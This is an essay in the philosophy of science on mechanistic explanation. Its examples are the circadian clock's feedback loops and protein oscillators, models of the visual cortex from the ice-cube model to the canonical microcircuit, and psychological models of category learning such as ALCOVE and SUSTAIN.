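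Hodgkin and Huxley needed a power well above one largely because the potassium channel has several sensors. If a gate opens only when several independent units are all in position, it opens late, because even the slowest unit must be in position, and it closes promptly, because one unit leaving is enough. The potassium conductance follows this pattern, which led them to a fourth power. Craver is right that nobody in 1952 could have inferred four sensors from the fit, since quite different equations would have fitted too. But calling the match "merely fortuitous" goes too far, because the sensors that make it partly true also shaped the curves Hodgkin and Huxley were fitting.

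## The circadian clock: a feedback loop with question marks

Hodgkin and Huxley described in words what their equations left out. Biologists who study circadian rhythms, the daily cycles of living things, often mark such gaps with question marks in their diagrams, so it is fairly easy to see which gaps they knew about, which they filled and which they missed. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen have returned to this field more often than to any other.

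### A rhythm that continues in the dark

In 1729 Jean-Jacques de Mairan put mimosa plants in a dark cupboard and found that their leaves kept opening and folding every day. Light therefore did not directly drive the movement, but another daily cue, such as temperature, might have. Later recordings made that unlikely. A mouse in constant darkness starts running somewhat earlier each day because its own cycle lasts a little less than 24 hours, whereas a daily outside cue would have held the cycle to exactly 24.

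Light resets the rhythm, and the effect depends on the timing. In 1960 Patricia DeCoursey gave flying squirrels, which are active at night, ten-minute pulses of light in otherwise constant darkness. A pulse near the start of a squirrel's active period delayed its running, a pulse 8 to 12 hours later advanced it, and a pulse during the squirrel's daytime had no effect. An explanation of the clock has to cover this resetting, the rhythm's period and its persistence. UC San Diego's *An Introduction to Chronobiology Part II* contrasts a self-sustained oscillator, which keeps going without damping out, with a pendulum clock, which runs down and has to be restarted.

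The first known part of the mechanism came from fruit flies. In *Clock Mutants of Drosophila melanogaster*, Konopka and Benzer (1971) described one mutant strain with no rhythm, one with a 19-hour cycle and one with a 28-hour cycle. All three mutations appeared to affect the same gene, which they named *period*. Konopka and Benzer recorded when adult flies emerged from their pupal cases, and used infrared beams, which flies cannot see, to record when individual flies moved about. The mutations changed both rhythms in the same way, so the gene seemed to affect a common clock rather than a single behaviour.

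The fast and slow strains were better evidence than the arrhythmic one. A mutation can stop a rhythm by making an animal sick, but it is harder to see how general ill health would give a fly a regular 19-hour day. Konopka (1972), in *Circadian Clock Mutants of Drosophila melanogaster*, also reported that the mutants behaved the same way at any temperature from 18 to 25 °C, although chemical reactions normally speed up with warmth. These results did not show what the gene did. Biologists could not measure its products until they could clone genes, in the 1980s, so *period* remained a black box with a known effect on the fly's rhythm.

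### The loop of 1990

A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA (transcription) and then building a protein from the copy (translation). Biologists already knew that the level of PER, the protein made from *period*, rises and falls daily. In *Feedback of the Drosophila period gene product on circadian cycling*, Hardin, Hall and Rosbash (1990) showed that the level of *period* RNA does too. They extracted RNA from the heads of flies killed at successive hours. In normal flies the level peaked around the time the lights went out and was lowest an hour or two before they came on again. In the short-period mutants it peaked earlier, and in constant darkness it cycled about every 20 hours instead of every 24.

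The mutation alters the PER protein, but it also changes the timing of the RNA from which the cell makes that protein. Hardin and colleagues inferred from this that PER somehow reduces its own production, forming a feedback loop. When PER is scarce, the cell makes more of it. As PER builds up, production falls, the existing protein breaks down, and the cycle begins again.

The researchers drew the loop with question marks. Bechtel and Abrahamsen explain in *Diagrams as Vehicles for Scientific Reasoning* that the diagram showed three possible sources for the feedback: PER itself, some other substance that PER helps to make, or some behaviour of the fly that depends on PER. It also showed two possible targets, transcription and translation. This gave six combinations, and an experiment could rule out several at a time.

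Biologists soon found that the RNA level changes mainly because the rate of transcription changes, which identified transcription as the target of the feedback. Zeng, Hardin and Rosbash (1994), in *Constitutive overexpression of the Drosophila period protein inhibits period mRNA cycling*, then narrowed down where the feedback comes from. They made flies that constantly produced too much PER in only one set of light-sensing cells in the eye. This suppressed the RNA rhythm in those cells but not in other cells that use the gene. If PER had acted through the fly's behaviour, the excess should have disturbed the rhythm elsewhere too.

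It was still not clear how PER reached the gene. The answer involved a second protein, TIM, made from the gene *timeless*. Sehgal, Rothenfluh-Hilfiker and colleagues (1995), in *Rhythmic Expression of timeless*, found that *timeless* RNA rises and falls in step with *period* RNA and that its rhythm depends on both proteins. PER and TIM enter the cell nucleus as a pair, but neither has a region that binds DNA. Instead, they act on another pair, CLOCK and CYCLE, which switches the *period* gene on. Bechtel and Abrahamsen remark that this was more complicated than the 1990 diagram had shown. The diagram's question mark was in the right place, but it stood for several parts and activities.

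TIM also helped explain how light resets the clock, because light causes the fly's cells to destroy TIM. Early in the night, the cells still have plenty of *timeless* RNA and replace the lost protein, which delays the cycle. Late in the night, they have little RNA left, so the repression ends early and the cycle advances. DeCoursey had found the same pattern in squirrels, although mammals reset their clocks through different molecules.

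The loop also needs a delay. If PER shut off its own gene at once, its level would stay steady. In 1998 Michael Young's laboratory reported a gene, *doubletime*, whose protein attaches phosphate groups to PER, marking it for destruction. PER bound to TIM is protected, so PER cannot build up until the cell has made enough TIM, and it lags hours behind its own RNA.

By 2001, Stacey Harmer, Satchidananda Panda and Steve Kay could draw most of these steps without question marks in a review, but they added two new ones. CLOCK also cycles, which suggested a second loop, but nobody knew what controlled its gene. It was also unclear how the clock passes timing information to the many other genes it regulates. Biologists have since answered the first question by identifying one protein that represses the *Clock* gene and another that activates it a few hours later. Neither question could have appeared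 on the 1990 diagram, because it did not yet include CLOCK.

### Why a list of parts does not show a rhythm

If every part and arrow in the 1990 loop is correct, working through the steps described above in one's head suggests that the loop would oscillate. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that this gives at best a qualitative understanding. One cannot determine this way whether the oscillations would be regular or last long enough to count as a circadian rhythm.

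A small calculation shows how far intuition can mislead here. Let M be the amount of RNA and P the amount of protein, with each breaking down in proportion to its own level:

dM/dt = f(P) − aM

dP/dt = bM − cP

The function f falls as P rises, which is the negative feedback, and a, b and c are positive constants. This simplest reading of the diagram never produces a lasting rhythm. M and P may swing a few times, but they always settle to constant values, however steeply f falls. Lasting oscillation becomes possible with a third stage, such as protein that has moved into the nucleus. But if f has the common form 1/(1 + Pⁿ) and each substance still breaks down in proportion to its level, n must exceed 8, which means extremely sharp repression. The diagram alone therefore doesn't determine whether the system can keep time.

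In 1995 the Belgian theorist Albert Goldbeter built a model of the loop with more of the known biology in it. PER gains one phosphate group and then a second before it can enter the nucleus, where it represses its gene. He gave each substance its own equation, and the one for RNA is

dM/dt = v_s Kⁿ/(Kⁿ + P_Nⁿ) − v_m M/(K_m + M)

The first term is the rate of transcription, which falls as P_N, the PER in the nucleus, rises. K is the level of P_N that halves transcription. The second term is the breakdown of RNA, which levels off when there is more RNA than the cell's enzymes can handle. Goldbeter set n at 4, so that transcription drops from 94 per cent of its maximum to 6 per cent as P_N rises from half of K to twice K. With the extra steps and the limits on breakdown, this drop was sharp enough for the model to settle into a steady rhythm of about 24 hours.

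This was a recomposition, but it was weaker evidence than Hodgkin and Huxley's calculation, because Goldbeter had few measured rates and chose values that gave the right period. His model showed that such a loop could keep a daily rhythm, which had been in doubt. This was a how-possibly result, since it did not show that the fly's rates lie in the range where the loop oscillates.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen call this combination of methods dynamic mechanistic explanation. Researchers identify the parts and operations by experiment, then use equations to find out how the whole behaves over time. Bechtel and Abrahamsen worry that Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism, with its starting and finishing conditions, keeps attention on linear processes. A clock has no finishing condition, and the effect of each operation depends on what the others did some hours earlier, which is difficult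 to follow along a chain of arrows.

Modellers still use the diagram. Goldbeter labelled each part and arrow in his own drawing with its variable or rate, then wrote his equations from the drawing. His variables therefore stand for substances that biologists can measure, unlike n, m and h in the 1952 equations. As biologists found more parts, he and Jean-Christophe Leloup added them to the model. Between 2000 and 2004, they used the larger models to show how light could entrain the loop, and how altering the loop could reproduce advanced sleep phase syndrome, in which people fall asleep and wake abnormally early. The reliability of these results depends on the rates that the modeller puts in.

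### Cells that keep one another in time

The fly diagrams and Goldbeter's equations describe the inside of one cell, which turned out to be only part of the explanation in mammals. The main mammalian clock is the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a cluster of about 20,000 nerve cells at the base of the brain. In 1995 David Welsh and colleagues separated these cells in a dish and recorded them for weeks. Individual cells fired in daily rhythms, but out of step with their neighbours and with somewhat different periods.

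Coupling synchronizes the cells, and it can also keep them rhythmic when the feedback loop inside them is damaged. In 2007 Welsh, Andrew Liu and others studied mice that lacked the clock gene *Per1* or *Cry1*. Most cells from these mice lost their rhythm when isolated, but slices of the intact cluster, where the cells still exchanged signals, kept time well.

For this reason, Bechtel argues in *Mechanists Must be Holists Too* that stable rhythms depend on how the cells synchronise, and that mechanists need computational models to place a mechanism within the larger system. Zeng and colleagues' result still stands, since PER does act inside the cell that makes it, but researchers revised the assumption that regular timekeeping could be localised there. No question mark on the fly diagrams had flagged that assumption, because the diagrams stopped at the edge of the cell.

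### Three proteins in a test tube

A more serious challenge to the loop came from cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that live by photosynthesis. Biologists showed only in the early 1990s that cyanobacteria have circadian rhythms. In 1998 Masahiro Ishiura and colleagues identified three genes that the rhythm requires, *kaiA*, *kaiB* and *kaiC*. By then the feedback loop was the accepted mechanism in flies and mice, and Ishiura's group proposed one for cyanobacteria too.

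In *Imagining Mechanisms with Diagrams*, Sheredos and Bechtel examine how researchers drew a diagram of a possible feedback loop in the cyanobacterial clock. Arrows for transcription and translation run from the genes to the proteins, and feedback runs the other way. A hatched box covers an unknown part of the loop, and question marks appear beside unidentified components labelled X and Y, unidentified proteins that bind DNA, and the word "Interactions". Few of these elements came from data about cyanobacteria. If the bacteria had a loop like the fly's, something had to cause a delay and something had to act on the DNA, so the researchers included a place for each in the diagram.

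The evidence for the loop looked strong, but it showed only that the clock needs the three Kai proteins in suitable amounts, not that the rise and fall of their production keeps time. The *kai* genes were expressed rhythmically, mutations in them changed that rhythm, and switching off or overproducing any of the three abolished it. A more direct test is to supply the protein at a constant rate. Aronson, Johnson and colleagues had done this in bread mould with its clock gene *frequency* (*Negative Feedback Defining a Circadian Clock*), and no constant level of expression restored a normal rhythm. This was good evidence for a feedback loop in mould, and it encouraged biologists to expect one in other organisms.

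In 2005 two papers from Takao Kondo's group showed that cyanobacteria can keep time without a transcription-translation feedback loop. Jun Tomita and colleagues kept the bacteria in darkness, or gave them drugs that block transcription or translation, and KaiC went on gaining and losing phosphate groups in a regular cycle. Masato Nakajima and colleagues then mixed the proteins KaiA, KaiB and KaiC in a test tube, with ATP for energy, and the cycle still ran with a period of about a day. The period hardly changed with temperature. When they used KaiC from mutant strains with unusual periods, the period in the tube matched that of the living mutants.

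This experiment was a recomposition with the actual parts, and it avoids the weakness of Goldbeter's model because nobody chose the rates. It showed that the three proteins and ATP are sufficient for a circadian rhythm, without gene expression. It did not rule out a role for gene expression in living cells, and later experiments indicate that feedback on the *kai* genes helps keep the rhythm steady while the bacteria grow.

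The result also opened a new gap, because biologists had models of how a transcription loop could oscillate but none of how a cycle of adding and removing phosphate groups could. KaiC has two phosphate sites, and each addition or removal is in principle reversible, so the mixture should settle into a balance. Something had to push the cycle in one direction. In 2007 Tetsuya Mori and colleagues proposed that KaiC changes shape after binding KaiB. They had little direct evidence but included a simulation showing that the idea could work. The same year Michael Rust and colleagues found that the two sites gain and lose their phosphates in a fixed order. Biologists now accept that KaiA speeds up the addition of phosphate until KaiB binds to KaiC and captures KaiA, and then the phosphates come off.

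Sheredos and Bechtel count the 1998 diagram as an "imaginative success" even though its central claim was false, because it combined the known data into one possible mechanism and identified what to study next. The question mark after "Interactions" supports their view, since researchers spent the next fifteen years studying the relations between the Kai proteins. This was the diagram's most useful question, and its answer did not depend on the proposed transcription loop being right. But the question marks covered only the parts that would complete that loop. Ishiura and colleagues wrote in their text that they merely "suggest" the loop, and nothing in the drawing showed that doubt.

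Researchers still dispute how far the lesson extends to animals. In 2011 John O'Neill and Akhilesh Reddy reported a daily cycle in the oxidation of certain proteins in human red blood cells, which have no nucleus and so cannot transcribe genes. In 2020 Reddy's group reported rhythms in tissue from mice without *Bmal1*, the counterpart of the fly's *cycle* gene. Rosbash and others reanalysed the data and argued that the evidence for those rhythms was weak. The loop's defenders can point to the flies and mice that lose their daily behaviour when a clock gene is missing. Their critics reply that losing the behaviour does not prove that timekeeping has stopped inside the cell, a distinction that researchers had to draw after the work on cyanobacteria. Nobody has yet made an animal's clock run in a test tube from a few purified proteins.

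### What the drafts of a diagram reveal

Published diagrams show where researchers put question marks, but not when they added them. For *Constructing Diagrams to Understand Phenomena and Mechanisms*, Sheredos and Bechtel obtained dated drafts of the figures in two papers from one laboratory that studies the cyanobacterial clock. The work is part of a series of studies with Abrahamsen and Daniel Burnston.

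Mark Paddock and colleagues (2013) asked which stage of KaiC's cycle signals the time to the rest of the cell. The first figure in their paper shows four stages, each with a dotted arrow to the word "Output?". The team removed KaiC, after which the activity of genes that normally peak at dawn stayed high and that of genes that peak at dusk stayed low. They then added one of four altered versions of KaiC, each imitating a single stage. Only the version that corresponds roughly to the middle of the night changed the genes' activity.

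The drafts complicate Bechtel and Abrahamsen's view that question marks are a strong sign that researchers are still using a diagram to reason about a mechanism in flux. The arrows to "Output?" entered the manuscript in March 2013, but a draft from the previous December already shows which stage drives the output. Uncertainty about the output had directed the experiments, but the team had resolved it by the time anyone drew it in this figure. The question mark served to introduce the answer to readers.

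The drafts of December and January leave out RpaA, a protein that biologists already knew was important for the clock's output, and no question mark shows the gap. The new signal did not seem to work through RpaA. The team had run experiments removing RpaA, KaiC or both, and concluded from them that there are two output pathways with opposing effects. From March they tried to fit both pathways into one picture. They went through seven increasingly crowded versions, then abruptly switched to a much simpler design in April.

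The second paper, by Susan Cohen and colleagues (2014), reports that KaiA and KaiC gather at one end of the cell at night. Its final figure developed in the opposite direction, starting as a bare sketch and gaining detail. Sheredos and Bechtel conclude from the two histories that scientists begin with partly connected pieces of knowledge and come to understand them as a whole only by trying to draw them for others.

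Two figures from one laboratory are a narrow basis for that claim, and drafts show how a figure changed but not whether the team's understanding changed too. Cohen's team had largely settled its evidence before drawing began, so its revisions could reflect only the difficulty of showing space, time and chemistry in one picture. Paddock's drafts are better evidence because the mechanism itself gained a second pathway between January and March, but the dates don't show whether drawing the diagram led the team to that pathway or the team had worked it out before drawing it.

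## The visual cortex: when an incomplete model is worth pursuing

Biologists studying the circadian clock mostly worked by revising one diagram. Researchers studying the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, did this too. But around 1990 one group set aside David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's "ice-cube" model and built another that was less detailed and, at first, explained less. The philosophers Philipp Haueis and Lena Kästner use the history of the ice-cube model to ask when it is reasonable to work on a new model that looks inferior.

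### Cells that respond to lines

Signals from the retina reach V1 through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. Each cell along this route has a receptive field, the patch of the retina where light affects its firing. In the retina and the relay, these fields are round. Light in the centre of the field excites one common type of cell, and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, so the cell responds well to a small spot and poorly to even illumination.

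In 1958 Hubel and Wiesel spent hours showing spots to a cell in a cat's V1 and got almost no response. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalls that the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun" as they slid in a glass slide with a black dot on it. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line was within a narrow range of angles. *Brain Mechanisms of Vision* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1979) reports that turning the line 10 or 20 degrees away from a typical cell's best angle greatly weakens or abolishes the response.

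They called some of these cells simple. A simple cell's field has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, with straight borders between them, so the cell responds only when the line is at the right angle and in the right place. Complex cells also need the right angle, but respond to the line anywhere in their field.

In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme for simple and complex cells. If a simple cell receives input from several geniculate cells whose round fields lie in a row, a line along the row will excite them all at once. If a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places, it will respond wherever the line falls. This was a how-possibly model. Nearly twenty years later Hubel still wrote that nobody knew the exact connections, though "it is easy to think of plausible circuits". He also noted that the scheme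 probably could not explain why about half of all complex cells respond much better to a line moving one way than the other, which seemed to require inhibition with a time delay.

### Two sets of columns in one block

In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle pushed electrodes straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. The cells along each path mostly responded to the same kind of touch, and he called such a vertical group a column. Hubel and Wiesel found that V1 has columns of cells that prefer the same angle. When they moved an electrode sideways through a monkey's V1, the preferred angle typically changed by about 10 degrees every 25 to 30 micrometres. At that rate, a full set of angles, 180 degrees, spans roughly half a millimetre.

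V1 also has ocular dominance columns, in which cells respond more strongly to one eye than to the other. Despite their name, these are curving slabs about 0.4 millimetres wide. Hubel and Wiesel made them visible by injecting a radioactive amino acid into one eye. Nerve cells carried it to the cortex, where it showed up in stripes.

The ice-cube model, first published in 1972, combines the two systems in one block of tissue. The slabs for angle run perpendicular to the slabs for the eyes, so the block contains every angle for each eye. Hubel and Wiesel estimated that a piece of cortex about 2 millimetres square has all the cells needed to analyse the lines and edges in its small part of the view.

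Haueis (2016), in *The life of the cortical column*, argues that this model summarises fifteen years of experiments but adds nothing explanatory to the 1962 mechanism sketch. In *Mechanistic Inquiry and Scientific Pursuit* (2022), Haueis and Kästner count it as part of an explanation because it shows how the cells are organised. The later view seems better, because Hubel and Wiesel had no anatomical evidence for their wiring scheme and drew support for it from the discovery that columns group together the cells that the scheme has to connect.

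The model had several gaps. Hubel and Wiesel called the edges of the blocks arbitrary, because the lines in the drawing matched nothing they could see in the tissue. They also admitted they did not know what the ocular dominance columns were for. The model also left out colour, although *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968) had already reported that a small proportion of the cells were colour coded.

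Another gap was harder to notice because the model seemed to address it. In 1977 Hubel and Wiesel wrote that they would not expect connections between cells with different preferred angles, except perhaps inhibitory ones. The model therefore included no excitatory connections between columns, but researchers soon found that cells often send branches into neighbouring columns.

### Blobs, colour and sideways connections

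Around 1980 researchers began staining V1 for cytochrome oxidase, an enzyme that marks active cells. The stain revealed a regular pattern of blobs, each about 0.2 millimetres wide, along the middle of the ocular dominance columns. Margaret Livingstone and Hubel added the blobs to the ice-cube model, giving its blocks landmarks visible under a microscope.

The blobs then led Livingstone and Hubel to the gap about colour, which they had not planned to fill. They wrote in 1983 that they had started with an interest in the blobs. Cells inside the blobs responded to colour but not to angle, and cells between them did the reverse. Livingstone and Hubel injected tracers and found that the two groups connect to different stripes in the next visual area, V2. By 1988 they had a new model with separate pathways from the retina through V1 to later areas. One pathway is fast, colour-blind and suited to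 motion, and another is slower and carries colour and fine detail.

Wiesel, meanwhile, worked with Charles Gilbert on the connections. They recorded from inside single cells to learn what each responded to, then injected horseradish peroxidase, an enzyme that makes a cell's branches visible. From the results they drew a wiring diagram of V1, with three possible mechanisms for the connections between columns. In one, an excitatory branch from a neighbouring column ends on an inhibitory cell, so the neighbour's effect is inhibitory, much as Hubel and Wiesel had said it might be in 1977.

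Haueis and Kästner use Bechtel and Richardson's term "choice point" for a point where researchers must decide how to proceed. At this one, visual cortex researchers developed complementary models, which give different but consistent information about the same mechanism. This division of labour makes sense because each technique takes years to master and reveals only some of the parts, so a community learns more if its members study different parts.

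But the researchers had to work to keep the models consistent. Some cells between the blobs responded to colour differences, although they lay on a pathway that was supposed to be colour-blind. Livingstone and Hubel answered that these cells represent edges and that colour only modifies their response. Less committed researchers could have treated this finding, or the sideways connections, as evidence against the ice-cube model.

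### The canonical microcircuit

Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge at Oxford wanted to know how inhibition works in V1. Hubel and Wiesel had recorded from outside the cells, which shows when a cell fires. If the cell stops firing, the recording does not show whether other cells are inhibiting it or have stopped exciting it. The Oxford group recorded the voltage inside cells, where inhibition produces a distinct signal.

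The group found that most inhibition arrived during the best stimulus. If inhibition made cells selective by suppressing their response to the wrong stimuli, it should have been strongest during those stimuli instead. The wiring between inhibitory and excitatory cells also looked too unspecific to produce the selective suppression that earlier models required. In 1988 Martin concluded that the field needed new theories, and in 1991 he and Douglas published one, the canonical microcircuit.

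To build it, they electrically stimulated the fibres from the thalamus and recorded how cells in different layers responded. The model has three populations: excitatory cells in the upper layers, excitatory cells in the deep layers, and inhibitory cells. All three receive weak input from the thalamus and act on one another, and inhibition is stronger in the deep layers.

Weak input can be enough because the excitatory cells excite one another. In a simplified linear version, suppose the circuit feeds a fraction g of its activity back to itself as excitation. An input of size I then settles at

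activity = I / (1 − g)

With g = 0.8, the circuit multiplies its input by five. Inhibition that comes early enough can stop this build-up before it starts.

Douglas and Martin used the model to explain why some cells prefer one direction of movement, which Hubel had thought would require delayed inhibition. They joined two copies of the circuit, A and B. When a line moves in the preferred direction, input reaches A first, and A excites both itself and B. When the line moves the other way, the input first activates A's inhibitory cells, which stop excitation from building up in either copy. The model only needs inhibition to come earlier, not to be stronger, which fits the recordings that had shown no especially strong inhibition during movement in the wrong direction.

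Haueis and Kästner class the microcircuit as a competitor to the ice-cube model because the two models' descriptions of the same cells conflict. In the older ice-cube model, strong input from the thalamus passes up a hierarchy of cells, and the functional units are columns with definite edges. In the microcircuit, the input is weak, the cells' response depends mostly on feedback, and no unit has an anatomical edge.

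### Accepting a model and working on it

In 1991 the microcircuit left out columns and blobs, and it grouped cells into three populations, while Gilbert and Wiesel's diagram distinguished five types by layer. Douglas and Martin had used the microcircuit to explain preference for direction but had not yet shown how it would explain preference for angle. If the better explanation is the more accurate and complete one, why work on the microcircuit?

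The usual standards for explanations do not settle whether an incomplete model is worth pursuing. In *Discovering Patterns*, Kästner and Haueis (2019) distinguish two kinds of norm for research on mechanisms. Bechtel and Richardson emphasise the epistemic norm of making the phenomenon intelligible, while Craver and Darden emphasise the ontic norms of describing its causes accurately and completely enough to explain it. Kästner and Haueis argue that each pair also implicitly relies on the other's norms. Researchers decompose a system to make it intelligible, but whether this works depends on how the system is organised. They can find out that a description is inaccurate only after trying to make sense of the system with it.

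This seems right, but both norms mainly help in judging models that already exist, and give little guidance on which unfinished model deserves years of further work. Haueis and Kästner acknowledge the same omission in their own earlier account.

Some philosophers treat accepting a theory and pursuing it as separate decisions. A theory is pursuitworthy if it is worth working on, whether or not there is yet reason to accept it as true. Larry Laudan proposed in the 1970s that scientists may reasonably pursue the theory that is solving problems fastest, even if an older rival has solved more in total. His criterion can favor a promising new theory, but a theory needs some history before anyone can measure its rate of progress, and in 1991 the microcircuit model had almost none.

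In 2014 Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer proposed a criterion that requires less of a track record. A theory has programmatic character, even if it explains little so far, when it belongs to a framework of ideas and methods that lets researchers continue despite the theory's problems and work systematically towards solving them.

Haueis and Kästner answer that the microcircuit was worth pursuing because it had programmatic character. It came with a method for extending it, which was to start from the basic circuit and add only the details that a given phenomenon requires. Douglas and Martin wrote that the same principles could, in theory, explain preference for angle and several other properties with little modification. More generally, Haueis and Kästner think programmatic character lets researchers use a model to investigate parts of a mechanism that the model does not describe.

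They somewhat overstate the puzzle, though. They say the microcircuit appeared less accurate as well as less complete, because it left out known anatomy. But Craver treats accuracy and completeness as separate scales, so the omission made the microcircuit less complete without making it less accurate. It also fitted the new recordings of inhibition better than its rivals did, which already gave anyone who cared mainly about accuracy a reason to work on it. It is harder to explain why that reason should outweigh everything the model left out. The recipe does help with this, because it gave researchers a way to put the missing details back.

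### Recognising promise in advance

A criterion for pursuit is useful only if researchers can apply it before they know how the work will turn out. Part of the case for pursuing the microcircuit model was already clear in 1991. The model fitted recordings that its rivals did not, it had solved one problem, and its developers had listed the next problems and said how they would approach them.

Some of the evidence Haueis and Kästner cite came after researchers had begun pursuing the microcircuit model. By 2004 researchers had used its framework to produce a quantitative map of the connections in a cat's V1, and in 2007 another team adapted it to an area that controls eye movements. This work supports their claim that the model remained worth pursuing, but it cannot have been a reason to start. The microcircuit also did not do better than competing models on every point. In 1996 David Ferster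 and colleagues cooled a cat's cortex until most of its cells stopped responding, and the input that simple cells still received from the thalamus was tuned to angle about as sharply as before, as one would expect from Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 scheme.

The definition of programmatic character is ambiguous. It may require that a framework actually lead to solutions, in which case nobody can recognise programmatic character until the research has succeeded. Or it may require only a plan, which researchers can recognise early but which is easy to produce.

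The column is a good test of the second reading. In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex consists of columns that perform the same computation on different inputs, and he listed criteria for recognising a column in any area. When stained tissue showed no borders around columns, he suggested that the real unit was a much thinner "minicolumn", whose cells connect more strongly up and down than sideways. The framework had a strategy for dealing with its problems, and so had programmatic character in the weaker sense, yet it failed. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, report that in later anatomical work about 90 per cent of the synapses connected with cells more than 100 micrometres away from the minicolumn.

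It may still have been reasonable to pursue Mountcastle's theory in 1978, since a theory can be worth pursuing even if it later fails. But the example shows that recognising a theory's programmatic character in advance is weak evidence that it will succeed. Haueis and Margulies also suggest giving up on a concept when its problems persist despite better methods and all those problems hinder its main purpose. This criterion is sensible, but for the column the answer took decades to become clear.

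Haueis and Kästner conclude that every model in a shared line of research has programmatic character, as long as it helps researchers investigate beyond the parts it describes. This fits their claim that a community should pursue several models at once. But if the ice-cube model and the microcircuit both have programmatic character, it cannot be the reason to choose one over the other. It could guide a choice only if some models had more of it than others, and Haueis and Kästner do not say how to measure that. They also discuss only models that researchers went on using for years. A stronger test would be to rate all the rival models in a given year's papers, including those later abandoned, and then check which ratings proved right.

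### What the columns are for

Hubel and Wiesel thought the columns in V1 analyse edges and begin to combine the input from the two eyes. Researchers first assumed that ocular dominance columns serve stereoscopic vision, the perception of depth from the difference between the two eyes' views. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams, in a review subtitled "a structure without a function", argued that columns may have no function.

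Much of the evidence comes from comparing animals. Haueis and Margulies report that about 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined have no ocular dominance columns, and that others have them in only part of V1, although their vision is intact. The older stains might have missed the columns, so Li, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, silenced one eye and looked for genes that switch on when nerve cells are active, which show more directly which cells that eye drives. They still found no columns. Marmosets seem to form them only briefly while young, and *A simpler primate brain* (2014) raises the possibility that the columns seen in some adult primates are left over from development.

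The columns for angle raise a similar doubt. Rats and squirrels have cells that are sharply tuned to angle but not grouped into columns, so a cell evidently doesn't need to be in a column to detect a line. Grouping similar cells may still save wiring, as Hubel and Wiesel suggested, but that is a much smaller role than analysing the image.

Comparisons between species can also change. Biologists long believed that rodents have no ocular dominance columns, but *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes a similar grouping in mice. This weakens any argument that relies on rodents lacking them. The study does not show what the grouping does, and the researchers could not confirm that it relates to the map of the visual field as one model of column formation predicts.

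Some neuroscientists still regard columns as the working units of the cortex. *Columnar connectome* (2019) points out that the tens of thousands of cells in a column share a preference and respond together to a suitable stimulus. But this shows only that similar cells lie together. Critics accept that, but deny that the arrangement improves the animal's vision.

Haueis and Margulies conclude that neuroscientists should stop using "cortical column" as the name of a universal building block, though the term remains useful for studying development or testing new imaging methods. Those who still want a building block could adopt the canonical microcircuit, which can be defined without visible edges. But researchers have compared its wiring in only a few mammals, including cats, macaques and rodents, and do not know whether other mammals share it. *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) reported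 no consensus that the cortex has a canonical circuit.

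## Category learning: whether a psychological model is a sketch

Neuroscientists built their models of the visual cortex from recordings of cells, so other researchers could look for the models' parts in the tissue. Psychologists often explain an ability without mentioning the brain. They divide the ability into steps, write a program that carries them out, and check whether it makes the same choices and mistakes as people. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model is a mechanism sketch that neuroscientists have yet to fill in, or an explanation that could be complete without them. Much of the argument has been about two models of how people learn categories, ALCOVE and SUSTAIN.

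### How the two models sort animals

Both models build on one that Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. It represents each remembered item as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as size or colour, and it sorts a new item by its distance from those points. John Kruschke's ALCOVE (1992) implements this idea as a three-layer network, with a node for each feature, each remembered item and each category. An "attentional gate" on each feature sets how much that feature counts in the current task.

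Suppose a child knows that robins and ostriches are birds and that dogs are mammals. Score each animal 1 or 0 for whether it flies, has wings and has fur. A robin is then (1, 1, 0), an ostrich (0, 1, 0) and a dog (0, 0, 1). The child now meets a bat, which is (1, 1, 1). It differs from the robin in one feature and from the ostrich and the dog in two. If all features count equally and similarity shrinks with distance d as e⁻ᵈ, then

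similarity to the birds = e⁻¹ + e⁻² ≈ 0.503

similarity to the mammals = e⁻² ≈ 0.135

The probability of answering "bird" is 0.503 / (0.503 + 0.135), or about 79 per cent.

SUSTAIN groups items into clusters that each summarise one or more items, and it starts with as few clusters as possible. Love, Medin and Gureckis (2004) explain that the model adds a cluster after a surprising event, and they also use the bat as their example. In a simplified run that ignores attention, the robin comes first and forms a cluster at (1, 1, 0) with the label "bird". The dog comes next. The only cluster gives the answer "bird", which is wrong, so the model adds a second cluster at (0, 0, 1) for mammals.

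The ostrich is nearer to the bird cluster, so the model answers "bird", which is correct. It therefore adds no cluster and moves the bird cluster towards the ostrich, say a tenth of the way, to (0.9, 1, 0). The bat is 1.1 from the bird cluster and 2 from the dog cluster. The clusters inhibit one another, so only the nearest produces an answer, which is again "bird". After feedback that a bat is a mammal, the model adds a third cluster at (1, 1, 1), which the next bat will match exactly. The full model also learns which features to attend to.

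Neither model refers to specific parts of the brain. Their developers describe them as networks with nodes and inhibition, but a node stands for a feature, a remembered animal or a category, and the program doesn't specify which cells, if any, perform the node's function.

### The thesis that such models are sketches

A functional analysis explains a capacity by dividing it into simpler ones. For example, a child's ability to do division can be explained by simpler abilities such as copying numbers and multiplying. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor argued in the 1970s that psychology is autonomous, meaning that such explanations can stand without any account of the physical parts involved. Piccinini and Craver (2011) reject this in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, arguing that a functional analysis is an elliptical mechanistic explanation, one that leaves out some of the structure.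 Once researchers supply the missing structure, it becomes a full mechanistic explanation and fits "seamlessly" with what neuroscientists know about the levels below.

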